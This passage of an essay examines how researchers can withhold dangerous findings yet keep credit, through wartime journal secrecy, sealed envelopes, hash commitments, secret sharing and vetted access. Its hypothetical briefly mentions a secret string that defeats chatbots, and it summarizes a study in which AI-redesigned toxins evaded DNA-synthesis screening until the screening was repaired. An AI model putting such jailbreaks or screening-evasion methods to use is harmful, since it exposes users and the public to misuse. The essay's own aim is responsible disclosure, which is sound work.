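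Secrecy kept at least one valuable result from Germany. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but agreed after a senior colleague made the same request. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

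A voluntary system relies on authors to recognize a danger. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, an element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons. They had not realized that neptunium was a step toward plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Their publication drew protests from as far away as Britain.

The *Physical Review* released many of the withheld papers in 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) quotes letters in which the editor, John Tate, discussed 18 of them with other physicists. The authors all wanted to publish. Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's committee on declassification, replied that such a paper belonged to its author and that nobody had a legal duty to ask permission, though he advised Tate to ask anyway.

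Two of the papers reported the discovery of plutonium. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted them in January and March 1941, and the journal printed them in April 1946 with the original dates of receipt. Five years of secrecy did not keep Seaborg and Edwin McMillan from sharing a Nobel Prize in 1951. But the dates may have made little difference, because no rival had published the same discovery in the meantime and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki had already made plutonium famous.

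### How missing papers alerted rivals

Journals can protect an author's priority while holding a paper back, but readers can still notice that papers are missing. TIME reported during the war that American journals had adopted voluntary censorship, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it appeared once a month instead of twice.

According to the Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own program.

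Flyorov had earlier helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. American physicists would normally have responded to such an important finding. In a recollection quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin said their failure to respond was "one of the foundations" of the Soviet belief in an American bomb project.

The missing papers revealed that a project existed, but not how to build a reactor or a bomb. In Bostrom's terms, the journals had limited a data hazard but created an attention hazard. They could have made the gap less obvious by printing more harmless work on the same subject, or by also withholding papers from several unrelated fields. But most nuclear physicists were busy with secret work, so more harmless papers would have been hard to find, and withholding unrelated papers would have delayed research that endangered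 nobody.

### The sealed envelopes

Joliot-Curie's team changed its mind about secrecy when France went to war in September 1939. On October 30 it deposited a sealed envelope, number 11,620, with the French Academy of Sciences, which had accepted such deposits since 1735. The envelope can stay closed, so its author can get a dated record of a result without letting a journal editor read it.

The envelope contained an account of the team's latest experiments with uranium and water. Kowarski had worked out how to calculate *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation of fissions divided by the number in the generation before. If *k* is 1.1, a hundred neutrons become 110 and then 121, and the reaction grows. It dies out if *k* is below 1. The team measured a value well below 1 and concluded that a uniform mixture of natural uranium and hydrogen would almost certainly never work. It also listed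 ways around the problem, such as using heavy water or separating the uranium into lumps.

The Academy opened the envelope in August 1948, after Kowarski pressed for it. By then it was too late to attach his name to the formula for *k*. Delime notes that scientists usually credit the formula to Fermi, because the French published nothing about it during the war.

The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) sets out the current rules for sealed envelopes. The Academy writes the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on a receipt for the author. A title is optional. The author may take the envelope back unopened or, after two years, ask a committee to open it. If several living authors made the deposit, all of them must sign the request, so any one of them can delay the opening. The Academy may open any envelope after a hundred years. A deposit gives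 no patent rights. *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission* (The Connexion) reports about 50 new deposits a year.

Sealed envelopes have sometimes brought people credit. Pour la Science (2013) reports that Charles Jackson, an American, described the use of ether as an anesthetic in an envelope that the Academy opened in January 1847. The Academy relied on his description when it awarded separate prizes to Jackson and his rival William Morton. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, deposited his work on random motion in February 1940 and died a few months later. His brother let the Academy open the envelope in 2000, and mathematicians then recognized Doeblin as a pioneer.

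Other envelopes show that a dated record guarantees neither that a result is correct nor that its author is credited promptly. In 1903 and 1904 the physicist René Blondlot published 14 notes on "N-rays", a supposed new form of radiation that does not exist, and deposited a sealed envelope before four of them. In 1901 Charles Bertolus proposed making light bulb filaments from tungsten, which later became standard, but the Academy did not open his envelope until 2010, when his priority could interest few people except historians.

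Halban and Kowarski fled to England in 1940 and used a British version of the same method. That December, an official of the Royal Society put one of their papers in the Society's safe, wrote to acknowledge it and entered it in a register, according to the Royal Society's *Letter and memorandum from J D Griffith Davies*. The physicist James Chadwick deposited others and sealed them with his thumbprint in red wax. Mills (2018) writes in *Nuclear secrets* that the papers covered the components of a reactor and how to make plutonium, and that the Society was to keep them sealed "until conditions allow".

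The Royal Society meant to print the papers eventually in its *Proceedings*, according to its catalog. But the envelopes stayed shut until 2007, more than 50 years after governments had released most of their secrets about reactors. History News Network's *70 year-old nuclear reactor instructions revealed* quotes the head of the archive saying that staff had only recently discovered them. The archive kept the papers secret, but nobody had the job of deciding when to release them. The Register's *Royal Society unearths top secret nuclear research* (2007) quotes a covering letter in which the person who forwarded some of the papers admitted, "I fear I forgot about them for some months".

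### Sealing a document with mathematics

Researchers can now get a dated record without giving anyone a sealed envelope. In a cryptographic commitment, the author publishes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the document. Charles Hoskinson used a hash when he posted about Anthropic's lattice paper.

In March, Hanna writes a document containing the string that defeats the chatbots, the search method and her name, and adds a long random string. She publishes only the hash of the whole document, somewhere that outsiders trust to record the date, such as a newspaper. When the university group announces the same discovery in June, she reveals the document, including the random string. Anyone can then compute its hash and check that it matches the one from March.

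A small example shows why Hanna needs the random string. Suppose the number 47 stands for her discovery, and a number's hash is the remainder when its square is divided by 1,009. The square of 47 is 2,209, so the hash of 47 is 191. If she published 191, an outsider could try all 100 numbers from 0 to 99 and find that only 47 has that hash.

So Hanna adds three random digits, 835, and hashes 47835 instead, which gives 232. The outsider now has to guess the random digits too. Every number from 00 to 99 gives 232 with at least one three-digit ending, so the outsider can no longer tell from the hash that the number is 47.

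However, this toy hash would let Hanna cheat. Because 52056 also gives 232, she could later pretend that she had discovered 52. Real hash functions prevent this. SHA-256, a common one, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different texts give the same result.

A real random string is also much longer. If it contains 128 random bits, an outsider who has guessed the document correctly must still search about 3 × 10³⁸ strings to confirm the guess. This would take around 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second, but Hoskinson's hash had no such protection.

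A matching hash shows that the document existed when the hash was published. It does not show that the result is correct. Blondlot could have published a hash of his paper on N-rays, which do not exist. Nor does it show that the author did the work, because someone could steal a colleague's draft and publish its hash as their own.

Hanna could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the right one. In the toy example, she could publish 100 hashes, one for each number from 00 to 99, wait for someone else to announce the answer, and then open the hash that matches. The French Academy makes this difficult by accepting only two envelopes a year from each author, but anyone can publish as many hashes as they like. Readers could help prevent this by giving credit only to authors who number their commitments publicly and eventually open all of them, including the wrong ones.

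Publishing a hash can also reveal when someone made a discovery, something Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hide in 2026. A lab could hide the timing by publishing a hash every Monday and hashing a blank page in weeks when it had nothing to record.

The hardest problems are practical. Hanna has to keep an exact copy of the document, since changing a single comma gives a different hash. A government cryptographer can't take a classified document home, so she would depend on her agency to preserve the file, let her publish the hash and one day release the text. Commitments also rely on the hash function being secure, so a researcher who had secretly broken SHA-256 could hardly use it to prove she was first.

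### Comparing the devices

A researcher needs more than a recorded date. Hanna may also want evidence that her result was good and that the idea was hers, and evidence that would persuade an employer to hire her while the result is still secret.

| Device | Who must be trusted | What can leak before release | Credit it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal that delays printing | Editors and reviewers | The content, and a visible gap in the journal | Priority and a later publication |
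| Sealed envelope | The archive | That a deposit exists | A date |
| Hash commitment | Whoever records the date, and whoever keeps the document | That something exists, and roughly when | A date |
| Third party with the full result | The third party's judgment and security | The content, if someone robs or hacks the third party | A date and an expert opinion |
| Access for vetted readers | The gatekeeper and every reader | The general finding, and the details if a reader is careless | Authorship, citations and some independent checking |
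| Scheduled declassification | The agency that controls the date | Little, unless the schedule itself is public | A full record, but a late one |
| Contribution records | Whoever writes and keeps them | The names of people worth recruiting or spying on | Each person's share of the work |
| Confidential references | The referee | That the candidate did something important | A better chance of a job, but no public priority |

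Unlike an archive, the third party in the table reads the result. It could test Hanna's string in March and later confirm that the string had worked. The Protein Data Bank already does something similar for structural biologists.

One trusted holder can be robbed, or can forget, as the Royal Society did. Hanna can reduce the risk of theft by dividing the secret. To split the number 47, she could give one custodian the random number 83 and another the number 64. The last two digits of their sum, 147, are the secret. Neither custodian can learn anything alone, but Hanna loses the secret if either loses a number. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a more flexible method. With it, Hanna could divide a secret among five custodians so that any three could recover it but two could not.

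### Vetted readers and the protein study

Vetted access preserves more credit than any method that hides the whole result, because the authors can publish a paper immediately. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organizations took this approach in October 2025, when they published a study of DNA screening in the journal *Science*.

Companies that make DNA to order screen requests with software that looks for genes resembling those of known toxins and other dangerous proteins. Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign 72 such proteins on a computer, so that each would have a different sequence but might still work. The screening programs missed many of the new versions. The researchers told the developers, who improved the software before the study appeared. The improved programs caught about 97 percent of the versions that seemed most likely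 to work.

The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but a reader can't use it to copy the sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the data and some of the code. Researchers who want them must apply, and the nonprofit decides who may see which parts.

As with GPT-2, the dangerous details could be separated from the main finding, so the authors gave up much less than Halban and Kowarski did. A weakness in widely used encryption might be harder to separate this way, because a cryptographer who learns which algorithm is weak, and roughly why, may be able to work out the rest.

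The gatekeeper also gains influence over other people's careers, because a scientist whose application fails can't check the results or write a follow-up paper. Like a staged release board, the gatekeeper might favor well-known institutions. Letting applicants appeal to a second body and publishing figures on who applied and who succeeded would make such favoritism easier to notice.

### When to open the record, and whose name is in it

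Scheduled declassification would have spared Halban and Kowarski their 66-year wait, because a fixed date does not rely on someone remembering the work. But nobody can predict when a result will become harmless. If the date is too early, officials will postpone it, and if it is too late, someone else may already have the credit.

It may be better to tie the release to an event. An agency could promise to publish its dated record within, say, six months of an outsider publishing the same result. By then much of the reason for secrecy has gone, and the secret discoverer has a chance of being named in textbooks alongside the public one. GCHQ disclosed its work on public-key cryptography 21 years after outsiders published theirs. The promise would need an exception for when the secret work goes further than the published work, and officials might be tempted to overuse it.

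Opening a record helps an individual get credit only if it shows who did what. Halban later testified that he, Joliot-Curie and Kowarski had agreed early in 1939 to stop attributing ideas to any one of them, because individual attribution might cause jealousy. The agreement was good for the team but makes it harder to divide the credit. Delime can still trace the improved calculation to Kowarski on September 21, 1939, because dated papers survive in the archives of the French atomic energy commission. IBM's "T attack" has no such public record.

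A team could write a short statement at the end of each stage of a project, listing who proposed, tested and corrected each idea. Every member would sign it or add an objection, and the team could publish a hash of the statement to show later that nobody had altered it. The members might still disagree, but historians would have their views from the time instead of recollections from decades later.

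A confidential reference is the only device in the table that can help someone get a job soon after secret work. But the new employer can't check it, so a generous referee can make an ordinary researcher look exceptional. Several independent referees would be more convincing, as would a panel that included experts from outside the candidate's organization. The panel could certify that a secret result was new and important without describing it, but its certificate would not earn the candidate citations, and a prize committee might reasonably refuse to rely on it.

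### Would credit encourage dangerous research?

If secret discoveries brought as much recognition as published ones, more people might go looking for dangerous results. Suppose Hanna, a researcher, must choose between two projects. The harmless one has a 40 percent chance of success and would bring her 10 units of recognition if it succeeded, an average of 4. The dangerous one has a 60 percent chance of success, but she would have to keep the result secret. If a secret result earned her only 2 units, the dangerous project would bring an average of 1.2, and she would choose the harmless one. If it earned her 10, the average would be 6, and she would choose the dangerous one.

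Once a researcher has made a dangerous discovery, low credit for secret work gives her a strong reason to publish, as when she can get 2 units of credit for keeping quiet and 10 for publishing. Joliot-Curie's team was in a similar position in 1939. More credit for secrecy makes researchers more willing to withhold a dangerous result, but also more willing to look for one.

In Hanna's case, a reward between the two extremes would reduce the conflict. If a secret result earned her 6 units of recognition, the dangerous project would bring her an average of 3.6, still less than the harmless one, and she would give up only 4 units by staying silent. Nobody can measure recognition this precisely, and the right level would differ between researchers.

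Another solution is to reward researchers for restraint rather than for the discovery. Breit wanted to acknowledge his authors' public spirit, and Szilard wanted to pay young physicists for the sacrifice of not publishing. But a researcher might start dangerous work to be paid for keeping it quiet, so a sponsor would need to limit the reward to projects that an independent group had approved in advance. The sponsor could also favor work that leads to a repair, as the protein study did.

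Researchers can't get advance approval for discoveries they make by accident. McMillan and Abelson did not see that their work on neptunium was relevant to bombs, and the Anthropic employee whose model found the 3SUM algorithm had asked it to improve encryption schemes. Crediting true accidents should do little to encourage dangerous research, because nobody can plan an accident, but it would give researchers a reason to describe deliberate discoveries as accidental.

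Records kept to give credit can also be used to assign blame. A signed list of who proposed and approved each experiment would identify the people responsible if the work turned out to be reckless, which might make some of them more careful. Sidney Gottlieb was able to destroy the MKULTRA files because the CIA held them, but he could not have destroyed a copy in someone else's archive.
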